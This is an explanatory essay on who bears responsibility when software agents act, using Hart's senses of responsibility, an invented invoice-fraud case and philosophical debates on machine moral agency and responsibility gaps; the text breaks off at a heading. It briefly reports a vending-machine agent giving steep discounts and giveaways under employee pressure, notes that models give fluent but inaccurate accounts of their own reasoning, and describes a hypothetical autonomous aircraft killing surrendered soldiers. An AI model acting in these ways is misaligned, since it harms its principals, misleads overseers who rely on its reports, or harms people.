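# Sharing responsibility with software agents: who answers for what they do, and how far they should be allowed to act

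## What software agents are, and the different things "responsible" can mean

A software agent is a computer program that pursues a task for someone and chooses its own steps. People use these programs to write software, run parts of a business and handle everyday errands. Because an agent chooses its steps, it can do things that neither its user nor its maker chose. When one of those things causes harm, people have to work out who answers for it and whether the agent should have had so much freedom. This is difficult partly because of how agents behave and, to a surprising degree, because the word "responsible" has at least half a dozen meanings that are easy to confuse.

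A software agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and chooses what to do. A standing order at a bank acts for its owner every month but isn't an agent, because it chooses nothing. The computer opponent in a video game chooses its moves but doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so it isn't an agent either.

Computer scientists have distinguished agents from other programs in different ways. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, saw the need for a formal definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from 1995 to 2024. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) are stricter,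 requiring systems to keep contributing to a goal over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find autonomy in all seven definitions, by which they mean the ability to work out and perform a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance.

That is a modest sense of "autonomy". Moral philosophers use the same word for something close to free will, and *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), in the magazine Technology and Society, attributes a common mistake to this double meaning. People hear that a program runs autonomously and infer that it can be responsible itself, or that the humans around it are less responsible. One of those conclusions may be right, but it would need a separate argument.

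### From shopping agents to language models

In the early 1990s a personal computer did nothing until somebody clicked or typed a command. Pattie Maes, who led the MIT Media Lab's research group on autonomous agents, thought this would become unworkable as computers took on more tasks. MIT News reported in 1995 that she expected users to delegate many of those tasks to software agents. The agents of the period were small. One, called Letizia, helped its user browse the web. Designers also described bargain finders that would travel from server to server, carrying the prices they had collected and a method for picking the best offer. In a 1995 interview that Rogers quotes in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes predicted that "people will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent", and gave the example of an agent that buys something its user does not want.

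The agents of 2026 run on large language models, systems that learn from large amounts of text and can plan in ordinary language. Developers connect the model to software that lets it fetch a web page or click a button, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) and others call tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these agents as less deterministic and less predictable, and in that respect more like a human than a computer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that employees liked, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees pressed for them, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. An improved version, with a second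 agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000.

### An early answer from the 1990s

Legal work on software agents predates language models. *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (Heckman and Wobbrock, 1998) uses imagined cases to examine what an agent's designer would be liable for under American law. In one, a consultant's agent damages a client's server, and the consultant blames the agent's developers. In another, "Stockbroker Stanley", an on-screen financier in a fine suit, gives terrible advice that costs thousands of users large sums. To win a negligence claim, the injured party has to prove that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, that the harm falls within the designer's legal responsibility (usually because it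 was reasonably foreseeable), and that the designer has no recognised defence.

Foreseeability is the weak point in the case for holding the designer responsible. A word processor responds predictably to a limited range of inputs. An agent on the internet receives data that no designer could list in advance, and if it also adapts to its user, two copies that start out identical may soon behave differently. Heckman and Wobbrock concede that this may be enough to excuse the designer, and that the user has little control over how the agent learns. Yet they reject the excuse "but my agent did it", which had failed in court, and insist that people are ultimately responsible, probably several of them together.

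These positions are hard to hold at once. If the designer could not foresee the act and the user could not control it, "people are responsible" does not yet pick out anybody. (Philosophers later gave this situation a name, the responsibility gap.)

In the journal version a year later, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) added advice for designers, much of it based on Jim Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards. Facts alone settle whether a clear standard applies, as with "shut off power if speed exceeds 120 km/hour". A fuzzy standard, such as buying a fabric if it will look attractive, also requires justifications. They advised that agents could make decisions under clear standards but should not do so under fuzzy ones. They also advised that no agent should have final authority over a crucial decision, or make decisions faster than a person can reasonably supervise. People now give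 agents fuzzy standards anyway. Claude's instructions for the vending machine included stocking what employees would want, which is about as fuzzy as the fabric example, and much of the appeal of a language-model agent is that someone can give it a task like that.

### Six senses of "responsible"

"But my agent did it" may be true in one sense of responsibility but no defence in the others. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated four senses in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain. Boxer examines the story in detail in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain gets drunk every night of the voyage and loses the ship with everyone aboard except himself. He blames the winter storms. The table applies Hart's four senses, and two more that later discussions need, to the wreck.

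| Sense | Meaning | In the shipwreck |
|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | Having a task or duty to carry out | The captain had to keep his passengers and crew safe. |
| Causal responsibility | Having made a difference to an outcome, with or without fault | His drinking helped to sink the ship, and perhaps the storms did too. |
| Liability | A legal requirement to pay or to undergo punishment | A criminal court convicted him, and a civil court made him liable for the loss. |
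| Capacity responsibility | Being able to grasp what the relevant norms require, reason about it and act accordingly | Rumour had it that he was insane, but the doctors disagreed. |
| Answerability | Owing others an explanation or justification | The families of the dead could demand to know why he drank. |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame because one did wrong with enough control and knowledge | He deserved blame, because he chose to drink and knew what his post required. |

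Causal responsibility has the fewest requirements. Boxer points out that storms, animals and inanimate objects can all have it, so a software agent can too. A user who says that the agent did it may be right about the cause, but that doesn't establish who had a duty to prevent the harm, who deserves blame or who pays.

Capacity differs from the rest because it is a condition for blame. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the source of the table's definition, notes that asking whether someone is responsible for an act may make no sense if they lack the right psychological capabilities. A moral agent is a being that others can properly praise or blame, and the standard example is a normal human adult.

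Legal liability and moral blame are better kept separate, though Hart treated them as two varieties of the same thing, since the law sometimes demands payment from people who did nothing wrong. Under strict products liability, which Heckman and Wobbrock describe, a producer can owe compensation for an injury despite having taken reasonable care. The justification is practical and involves no moral judgment of the producer. Producers can insure against the loss more easily than the injured customer can, and they are better placed to prevent the next one.

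Answerability, the ability to explain oneself, is the sense of responsibility that Hart arguably undervalued. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, takes up the complaint that philosophers have tied responsibility too closely to blame. If a stranger knocks you over and you ask why, the stranger may offer a justification (there was good reason to do it) or an excuse (there was good reason to be so frightened or confused). If someone else shoved the stranger into you, there may be no reasons to give, just as there would be none if a piece of furniture had fallen on you. For Gardner, answerability is the basic kind of responsibility, and it matters apart from any blame that follows, since someone who owes an explanation may have an excellent one. Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?*, adds that people are always responsible to some person or body within a social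 practice. The captain answers to a court for a crime, and to his employer for the way he did his job.

The senses also differ in when they apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* calls duties held beforehand prospective responsibility, and judgments made after the event, such as blame, retrospective responsibility. The two do not always go together. A captain who gets drunk on a calm voyage has failed in his duty even if nobody drowns, while a sober captain who loses his ship to an exceptional storm may deserve no blame. When someone is about to put an agent to work, only the duties exist, and people can still arrange who checks what and who can stop the program. If nobody settles this in advance, there will be very little basis for finding fault later.

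### Many hands

Besides its principal, an agent usually has a developer, who builds the model or the agent, and a deployer, who puts it to use in a particular setting. One party may fill more than one role, and several companies may share a role. The European Union's AI Act splits the developer's role in two, with separate duties for the provider of the underlying model and the provider of the system built on it.

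When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford entry (2012, revised 2023) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was bad, the claims about reliability were exaggerated, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most unrelated to patient safety, that she missed the one that mattered. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

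On Joel Feinberg's analysis, a person is at fault for a harm when their act caused it, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. Helen Nissenbaum observed that in computing, different people tend to meet different conditions. The programmer's carelessness makes the harm likely, and then a user who has not been careless triggers it.

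Agents spread responsibility across even more parties. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's provider has the technical knowledge but cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone else connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The deployer knows the setting but depends on the provider for information about the model. The firms that make the tools often fall outside the AI Act's main categories. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that the "user" who sends an agent its request may be another agent, which further separates the act from any human being.

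One person's being responsible for a harm does not rule out others being responsible too, as the philosopher John Ladd pointed out in 1989. So when many people contributed to a harm, that does not mean that nobody is responsible, or that each is responsible for only a small part. It does make the responsible people harder to find, and makes it easier for each of them to blame someone else. Whether there are also harms for which nobody is to blame is a separate question.

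### The invoice case

An invented case can illustrate these distinctions. A firm of twelve people lets a software agent pay its supplier invoices. The agent pays 400 invoices a month, averaging €900 each, for a total of about €360,000. One month it pays a forged invoice for €40,000, more than forty times the average. An employee had approved the invoice without reading it.

The firm's owner, and anyone who has to judge the matter later, needs answers to these questions:

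1. Can the agent itself be one of the responsible parties?
2. What do the humans answer for, if none of them meant to pay a forger?
3. How can an outsider, such as the bank, tell which agent made a payment and who stands behind it?
4. What evidence would show that an agent is reliable enough for this task?
5. Which payments should it make alone, which only with approval, and which not at all?
6. How should the parties divide the blame after a loss?
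7. Who has to bear the €40,000?

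## Deciding whether the agent itself can be one of the responsible parties

An agent that pays a forged invoice has helped to cause the loss. It is harder to say whether the agent can also deserve some of the blame, a question philosophers were debating about computers in general long before language models were used to pay bills. Most think that no machine built so far can deserve blame, but their reasons differ widely, and some are much better than others. Defenders of machine responsibility often argue only for a weaker claim, such as that a machine can do wrong or have a task of its own. Such claims are probably true of the invoice agent, but the case for blaming it is poor.

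### What it takes to deserve blame

A person deserves blame only if they had enough control, knew or should have known what they were doing, and could respond to reasons. A fourth condition, which gets less attention, is that blaming them must have some point, and that depends on their relation to everyone else.

The invoice agent does better on control, knowledge and reasons than one might expect. It could have held the forged invoice and asked about it instead of paying. The firm chooses the agent's tools and can switch it off, but employees work within limits too. If the agent had the supplier's payment history, it had the information that would have alarmed a careful bookkeeper, including the size of the invoice. It also responds to reasons, as far as anyone can see from outside. If the owner tells a good language-model agent that forgers are imitating a certain supplier, it will treat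 that supplier's next invoice differently.

Two limitations make it harder to treat a model as a responsible party. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, points out that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but others can hold them to what they said before. Models also give unreliable reports about their own workings. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews the experiments on this, including one in which Lindsey planted the representation of a concept in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. They did to a limited extent, but very unreliably. So if the owner asks the agent why it paid the forger, it may give a fluent explanation that is wrong.

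The agent does worst on the fourth condition. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, sorts the purposes philosophers have given for blame. Blame may deter people, make them more sensitive to moral reasons, bring a wrongdoer to feel remorse, register a protest, or give wrongdoers what they deserve. If the owner scolds the invoice agent, it will probably apologise, and the apology may read well, but the agent loses nothing. Unless somebody stores the conversation or changes the instructions, it will treat next month's forgery in the same way. If somebody does change the instructions, that changes the agent's behaviour and the scolding was unnecessary. Blaming the agent makes slightly more sense as protest, because people protest partly to one another, but then the audience is human. Gogoshin, who doubts the value of blame even among humans, simply assumes that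 AI systems cannot deserve it.

### Freedom, meaning and consciousness

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, concedes a good deal to the other side. On the standard philosophical account, behaviour counts as an action if an internal state causes an outward event, and the event affects someone whom it can help or harm. Computers can do all of this. What they lack, in Johnson's view, is the right kind of internal state:

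1. Moral responsibility applies only to behaviour that mental states cause, and one of those states has to be an "intending to act".
2. An intending to act comes from the freedom of whoever acts.
3. Computer systems have no intendings that come from freedom, even if we agree to call some of their internal states mental.
4. So computer systems are not moral agents.

Johnson illustrates the second premise with two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not, and the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act.

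One objection is that some computers are not deterministic either, so they may be free in the same way as humans. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether a computer's indeterminism resembles the human kind in the respect that matters for morality, which she admits is mysterious even in humans. That is a fair answer to the claim that machines are free, but it does not support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that the two kinds of indeterminism are alike in that respect.

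Her argument that artifacts can carry human purposes without being moral agents has held up better. A child might step on a landmine years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. No one is operating the mine at that moment, and neither its designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. But the mine differs from a falling rock because people designed it to explode and put it there. Johnson calls such artifacts moral entities and considers them far from neutral. She extends this to a program that injects a worm into vulnerable computers and learns from each attempt, until its designer and user no longer know exactly how it works. Their ignorance means they took a risk, and it does not shift any responsibility to the program. This reasoning fits a language-model agent quite well. It would hold even if the argument about freedom failed, because people would still have built and launched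 the agent.

Keshet brings the older argument up to date. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities, over and over. This is called sampling, and because of it an agent might pay an invoice on one run and hold back the same invoice on the next. From outside, that can look like making up one's mind. Keshet argues that it is nothing of the kind:

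1. Only a being that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires states that mean something to the being itself, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither. Their outputs get their meaning from the people who read them, as the reading on a thermometer does.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

Keshet is right that randomness makes an outcome unpredictable without making it anybody's choice, but this matters less to the argument than the title suggests. An operator can remove the randomness by setting the software to take the most probable token every time, and hardly anyone would think that this changes whether the agent is responsible. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, which functionalists reject because they hold that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, whatever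 it is made of. Keshet replies that even if a system's states played the right roles, this would not show that they mean anything to the system. He also replies to compatibilists, who think that people can be free even if everything they do has a cause, provided that they respond to reasons. He says that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a model.

This last reply is too quick, because a complete description of a bookkeeper's neurons would not mention reasons either, yet bookkeepers respond to them. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict human text and sample their own outputs only after training ends. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement, in which the model samples its own outputs as it attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Patterns in human text are therefore only part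 of what shaped such a model's behaviour, though reinforcement does not give it commitments. Whether its states mean anything to it is part of an old dispute about minds, which the details of sampling do not settle.

*Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency* proposes a simpler test: praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. But nobody has a dependable way to tell whether a machine is conscious, so a firm that needs to know this week whether its agent can share the blame could not get an answer from this test in time.

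### Why blame needs someone it can affect

Some critics of machine responsibility have found arguments that do not depend on a theory of mind. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, set consciousness aside and look at how organisations keep their members in line:

1. An organisation can hold someone responsible only if penalties reliably influence them.
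2. Human aversions to losing money, status or liberty are lasting and hard to remove.
3. A developer, an operator or an attacker can change or delete anything comparable in a digital system, often almost instantly.
4. So organisations have to allocate all responsibility to people, and none to digital systems.

If they fail to do this, they create what Schmitz and Bryson call an ethics sink, where responsibility is lost because people have assigned it to something that cannot hold it. The invoice firm would create one if it recorded "agent error" and closed the case. The employee who approved a payment without reading it would have no reason to change, and nobody would ask why approval had become a formality.

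Schmitz and Bryson argue that even an agent with aversions nobody could alter would make a poor member of a public body. People in an organisation can restrain one another because they have roughly equal power and similar basic motives, and they bring different moral outlooks to their work. An AI system can operate at a far larger scale, and copies of it would bring the same outlook to every case. This is a good reason not to build such an agent into a government, but it does not show that the agent could never be responsible, so the claim that digital systems can *never* be moral agents goes further than their argument supports. The argument is sound for present agents, because the owner of the invoice firm can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, including any that make it behave as if it feared punishment.

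Schmitz and Bryson compare AI to the rules and procedures of a bureaucracy rather than concluding that it is just another tool. These rules and procedures shape what officials do and extend what they can do, but the officials remain responsible. An official may cite an AI system's output to justify a decision, just as they may cite a procedure, but the official must still defend the decision.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, reach the same conclusion about software with a different argument. They consider the usual focus on knowledge and control a distraction, because humans often fall short on both. People have biases they do not notice, and when asked why they acted as they did, they often invent a plausible reason without realising it. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers still dispute how well some of the experiments behind these claims hold up. If every gap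 in knowledge or control removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. They therefore adopt the view that people hold one another responsible largely in order to become more responsible. On this view, being a responsible person is a skill that needs upkeep rather than a fixed trait.

On this view, holding someone responsible is an exchange. The injured person can express hurt or anger, and the one who did the harm can feel ashamed, apologise and take more care. This works only if both are vulnerable, one to the harm and the other to the reaction. Software is not vulnerable in this way, so it cannot take part.

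A medical example separates this from knowledge and control. Suppose a clinician gives a patient the wrong diagnosis and cannot say why, even afterwards. The patient still knows who has to answer for it. Now suppose an AI system makes the mistake, and a medical professional on a team only checks samples of its results from time to time. The patient does not know who has to answer, and the professional may not feel that it is their job. Finally, suppose this professional invented, built and deployed the system alone. They may understand the error no better, but it is obvious again who has to answer. Understanding is poor in all three cases, but in the second nobody stands in the right relationship to the patient, and a more capable system would not change that.

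In an earlier paper, which Vallor and Vierkant discuss, Gogoshin argued that a machine could count as responsible if it reliably behaved according to moral norms. On this view, it would not matter that the machine feels nothing, as long as engineers can correct its behaviour. Vallor and Vierkant answer that the purpose of holding people responsible is to form people who understand why something was wrong, so good behaviour alone is not enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher Milam, in which people steer an asteroid away from the earth without this making the asteroid responsible. They seem right about blame, but Gogoshin's proposal sensibly describes what the invoice firm needs from its agent, which is correct payments, and the firm can correct the agent without blaming it.

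Fenoglio gives the most general version of this line of thought. To be accountable is to hold a position among others who can challenge what you said, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. Because accountability depends on holding this position, improving an agent's abilities cannot make it accountable, just as someone may know the law better than any judge and still not be a judge. But societies can create positions, and have already done something similar for companies. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could create one for artificial systems.

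### The case for including the agent

Companies are not conscious, and people blame them all the time. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this parallel:

1. Some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, over and above their individual members.
2. They qualify because they pursue goals, can form judgments about what is right, and can act on those judgments.
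3. An AI system could in principle do the same.
4. So an AI system could in principle be a responsible moral agent.

List defends the first premise at length in an earlier chapter, *Group Responsibility* (2019). His conclusion about AI is tentative, and he considers it very hypothetical that AI systems might become conscious and so gain a stronger moral status.

The parallel is imperfect because a company has people in it and an agent does not. When a court fines a company, its managers worry and its shareholders lose money, and when customers are angry, someone there may be ashamed. The company's responsibility may not reduce to theirs, but without them it could not respond to blame at all. A defender of List can reply that the second premise concerns what a group can do, not how it does it. This reply works against the view that only a conscious being can be responsible. It does not help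 much against Vallor and Vierkant, who think that the exposure of particular people makes the practice effective, and that large corporations already escape it too easily. The parallel describes how an AI system might one day become responsible, but it gives no reason to think that the invoice agent already is.

List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its developers have designed it to be moral, or if someone has agreed in advance to take over its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first option demands too much of current technology, and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. The second option can settle who pays the €40,000, but signing an agreement does not make an innocent party deserve blame. The agreement therefore fills a gap in responsibility only where there are independent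 grounds for holding the group that signs it responsible.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, take a bolder course and change what "moral agent" means. They define a moral agent without mentioning free will, mental states or responsibility:

1. Something is an agent if it is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).
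2. An agent that can do good or evil is a moral agent.
3. Some artificial systems meet these conditions.
4. So some artificial systems are moral agents, even if they are not responsible for what they do.

Whether something meets the conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. An invoice agent changes state when an invoice arrives, and it may check for overdue bills without being prompted. The language model inside it usually stays the same during use, so the agent adapts only if the observer looks at the whole program, which may keep notes on suppliers and act on them later.

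Morality then becomes a threshold on something the observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil otherwise. For the invoice agent, the threshold might be zero payments to forgers. Paying a single forged invoice would then make the agent evil, which is an odd way to describe a program that paid the month's other 399 invoices correctly.

Schmitz and Bryson report the sanctions that Floridi and Sanders propose for an evil agent: monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of cyberspace, or delete it. Schmitz and Bryson object that this is ordinary computer security, and that swatting flies does not make flies moral agents, though they concede that the disagreement is partly about definitions. Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary has the advantage of letting a firm say that its agent did something wrong, and remove it, without first settling whether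 it has a mind. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, likewise separates being a moral agent from being a person. But a being that does wrong and cannot deserve blame for it is not a moral agent in the usual sense, and calling it one invites people to think that the blame has been assigned. Brey's (2014) term for artifacts that make a moral difference, "moral factors", is less misleading.

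Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic and Daniel Persson made a more modest proposal in 2008, suggesting that people should treat responsibility as a way of regulating a society. Roughly, they argue that people assign responsibility so that tasks get done safely, and that an intelligent system can take care of some tasks, learning and deciding as it goes. On this view, it makes sense to call the system responsible for those tasks, as one part of a larger arrangement in which designers, producers and maintenance staff have their own responsibilities. A critic will say that this is only a manner of speaking, and a risky one, because it may encourage the ethics sinks that Schmitz and Bryson fear. The defence is that nobody's duties get smaller. Because no one can test a system for every situation, the producer has to make sure that it works in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances and that further safeguards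 limit the damage when it fails. If a firm does run things this way, Schmitz and Bryson would have little to object to beyond the use of the word "responsible" for the system.

### What sharing could mean

"Sharing responsibility with an agent" can mean at least three things, and only some of them require the agent to be a moral agent.

Some people picture responsibility as a fixed amount that the parties divide between them. The invoice firm might assign half to the owner, 30 per cent to the employee and 20 per cent to the agent. These figures make sense as estimates of how much each contributed to the loss, even if the agent is not a moral agent. They make sense as shares of blame only if the agent can deserve its share. Otherwise, the firm has assigned a fifth of the blame to something that will never apologise, pay or improve because of it.

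It is also unclear how anyone would set the shares of blame. Between adults and children, people give the adults more, because adults can foresee more and have more control over the outcome. By that rule, the agent would often get more than the employee, because it can compare an invoice with years of records in seconds, while the employee has a minute between other jobs. The humans' share would shrink as the software improved, and a firm could reduce its own blame by buying a more capable agent. That is reason enough to reject ability as the rule for dividing blame between people and software.

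Alternatively, several parties may each be fully responsible. Suppose a payment needs two employees' approval, and both approve it without looking. Either could have stopped it, and neither can offer the other's carelessness as an excuse. If blame works this way, it hardly matters whether the agent can also deserve blame, which would require it to be a moral agent, because blaming it would not make the employees any less responsible. For cases like the invoice, where particular people neglected particular duties, this is the most accurate of the three.

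Responsibility may also belong to a group that includes both people and machines. Johnson says of the worm program that designer, artifact and user "acted as one". On this model, the supplier or the bank can hold the firm responsible for its payments without separating the agent's part from the employee's. Like the firm's filing system, the agent need not be a moral agent, but the group needs people who can answer for it. Llorca Albareda's *Uncovering the Gap* similarly argues that either responsibility for an AI system is spread among many people, which explains the apparent gap, or we have to accept that a collective can be responsible.

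Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, illustrate the first and third models. Passengers who watch a crime without intervening share responsibility, and Conte and Paolucci hold that each is less responsible the more bystanders there are. (Ladd's point that one person's responsibility does not exclude another's suggests that this is too generous to the bystanders.) Under collective responsibility, an outsider can demand that the group repair the harm, but the group decides which member bears the burden. For example, a mother who tells two children to clean their rooms holds both responsible if either room is still a mess when she comes home. Conte and Paolucci acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A firm that accepts responsibility only as a whole can hide a badly configured agent as easily as a careless employee.

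### Where an agent's responsibility begins and ends

The most useful distinction in Conte and Paolucci's paper is between primary and task-based responsibility. A party has primary responsibility for a harm it had the power to prevent or reduce, even if it didn't cause or intend the harm. This power covers the mental ability to foresee what will happen as well as the physical and institutional power to act. They restrict primary responsibility to parties that can deliberate, which a language-model agent can do at least in the sense of comparing options before acting. Task-based responsibility comes from accepting a job. Someone else then counts on the job getting done, stops worrying about it and gives up other ways of doing it, which adds to the loss if the job goes wrong.

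A task also has limits. In Conte and Paolucci's example, Mary agrees to send an urgent fax for her colleague John. Everyone understands that this includes waiting for the confirmation slip, so if she leaves without it, she has not done what she promised. It does not include phoning the recipient to ask whether the pages are legible, unless John asked for that and she agreed. If she breaks the machine while sending the fax, the damage is a new responsibility of her own.

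People fill in most of their instructions from a shared understanding of the job. An agent may have picked up some of this understanding in training, but the firm cannot count on it. If "pay the supplier invoices" is meant to include comparing each invoice with a purchase order and confirming any change of bank details, someone should write those steps down. Otherwise the agent can follow its instructions and still pay a forger, and the fault lies in the instructions.

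Conte and Paolucci believe that responsibility of this kind could apply to automated systems. But they define a party accountable for a harm as one that gives reasons for it, bears the consequences and may be punished. An agent can give reasons to some extent, but it can't bear consequences or be punished. Their category of vicarious responsibility covers such cases, where one party answers for another that lacks the recognised power to avoid harm. Parents answer for children in this way, and they suggest that a designer or user might do the same for an artificial agent.

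The table gives the position for a language-model agent of 2026, sense by sense.

| Sense | Can the agent hold it? | Where it begins and ends |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Yes | It begins when the agent's act makes a difference to the outcome, and extends to effects that nobody intended. |
| Role responsibility | Yes, in the limited sense of having a task | It begins when the principal assigns the task and supplies the means. It ends at the limits of the task, or when someone with authority takes the decision over. |
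| Answerability | Only in part | The agent can supply records and a possible explanation. People owe the justification, the apology and the remedy. |
| Blameworthiness | No | It could begin only if blame could reach the agent and lastingly change it, and if it understood why. |
| Liability | No | The law would first have to give agents legal personality. |

An explanation is only one kind of answer, which is why the entry for answerability may look ungenerous to a language model that will explain itself at any length. Vallor and Vierkant, following Duff, point out that an injured person may want a sincere apology, a remedy or a reform instead of an explanation. They also think that people can owe answers for things they did not do. If another car scrapes a friend's car while you are borrowing it, you are not to blame, but you still have to tell your friend what you saw and help with the police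 report. The owner of the invoice firm is in a similar position towards a supplier whose real invoice went unpaid because the money went to a forger.

Deception by an outsider changes some of these entries. The agent caused the payment, however clever the forgery was, but its primary responsibility depends on whether it had the power to detect the fraud. If the forger had broken into the supplier's email account and copied its invoices perfectly, for a typical amount, neither the agent nor a careful employee may have been able to tell. In that case the forger is to blame, and nobody at the firm needs to be. But this invoice was large enough to be a warning. If the agent missed that warning because the firm had never given it access to past payments, the firm, not the agent, had the power to prevent the loss.

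Conte and Paolucci hold that a party may, and sometimes must, neglect a task to prevent something worse. Suppose the agent's task is to pay on time, and paying this invoice late would incur a €200 fee. Holding the payment for a day breaks the instruction and risks €200 to protect €40,000. The agent should hold it, and the firm should have given it permission in advance.

An override by the principal moves responsibility from the agent to the principal. If the agent stops the invoice, reports that the bank details are new, and the owner orders it to pay anyway, the agent still makes the payment and so remains one of its causes. But the agent's task is now only to give the warning and carry out the order. The owner has the power to prevent the loss and bears any blame for it. In the actual case, nobody overrode the agent. The employee who approved the invoice had the power to stop the payment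 and the task of checking it, and the agent's mistake doesn't change that.

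## What the humans answer for when an agent does something nobody chose

The employee who approved the forged invoice is easy to blame, because they were supposed to check it and didn't. Blame is harder to assign when no employee approves the payment. Suppose the firm tests its agent for months and then lets it pay any invoice under €5,000 by itself. The agent misreads a genuine invoice for €450 as €4,500 and pays it, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra €4,050. Nobody forged anything, the owner was careful, and the developer never chose this payment. People would blame a bookkeeper who misread the figure, but here there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they have argued for more than twenty years about whether such gaps exist.

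### How the gap arises

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He begins with the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The arrangement is fair because responsibility goes to whoever had control. With machines that learn, Matthias argues, nobody has enough of it:

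1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack that control.
3. So it is unjust to hold them responsible for what it does.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
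5. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Even with a mathematical proof that the lift will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, nobody can use that proof to predict what it will do this morning. The mistake is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine cannot learn by trial and error without making errors.

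A language-model agent fits this description only in part. The model inside it usually stays the same during use, so the developer does not lose control the way the lift's manufacturer does. But Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. People can find out what it will do only by testing it, and they cannot test it on every invoice it will receive.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error, and it has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow rules out the candidates one by one:

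1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the buyers about the risk, and an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it.
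4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias accepts the machines and wants morality and law to adapt to them, while Sparrow insists that a person be responsible and would therefore keep the machines out of war. He bases that demand on respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. The demand has much less force in bookkeeping. A firm does not wrong its suppliers just by using a payment method whose mistakes are sometimes nobody's fault, so Sparrow's ban does not extend to the invoice agent. His way of eliminating the candidates for responsibility still applies to it, and most of the replies to him concern one of those candidates.

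### Blame for taking the risk

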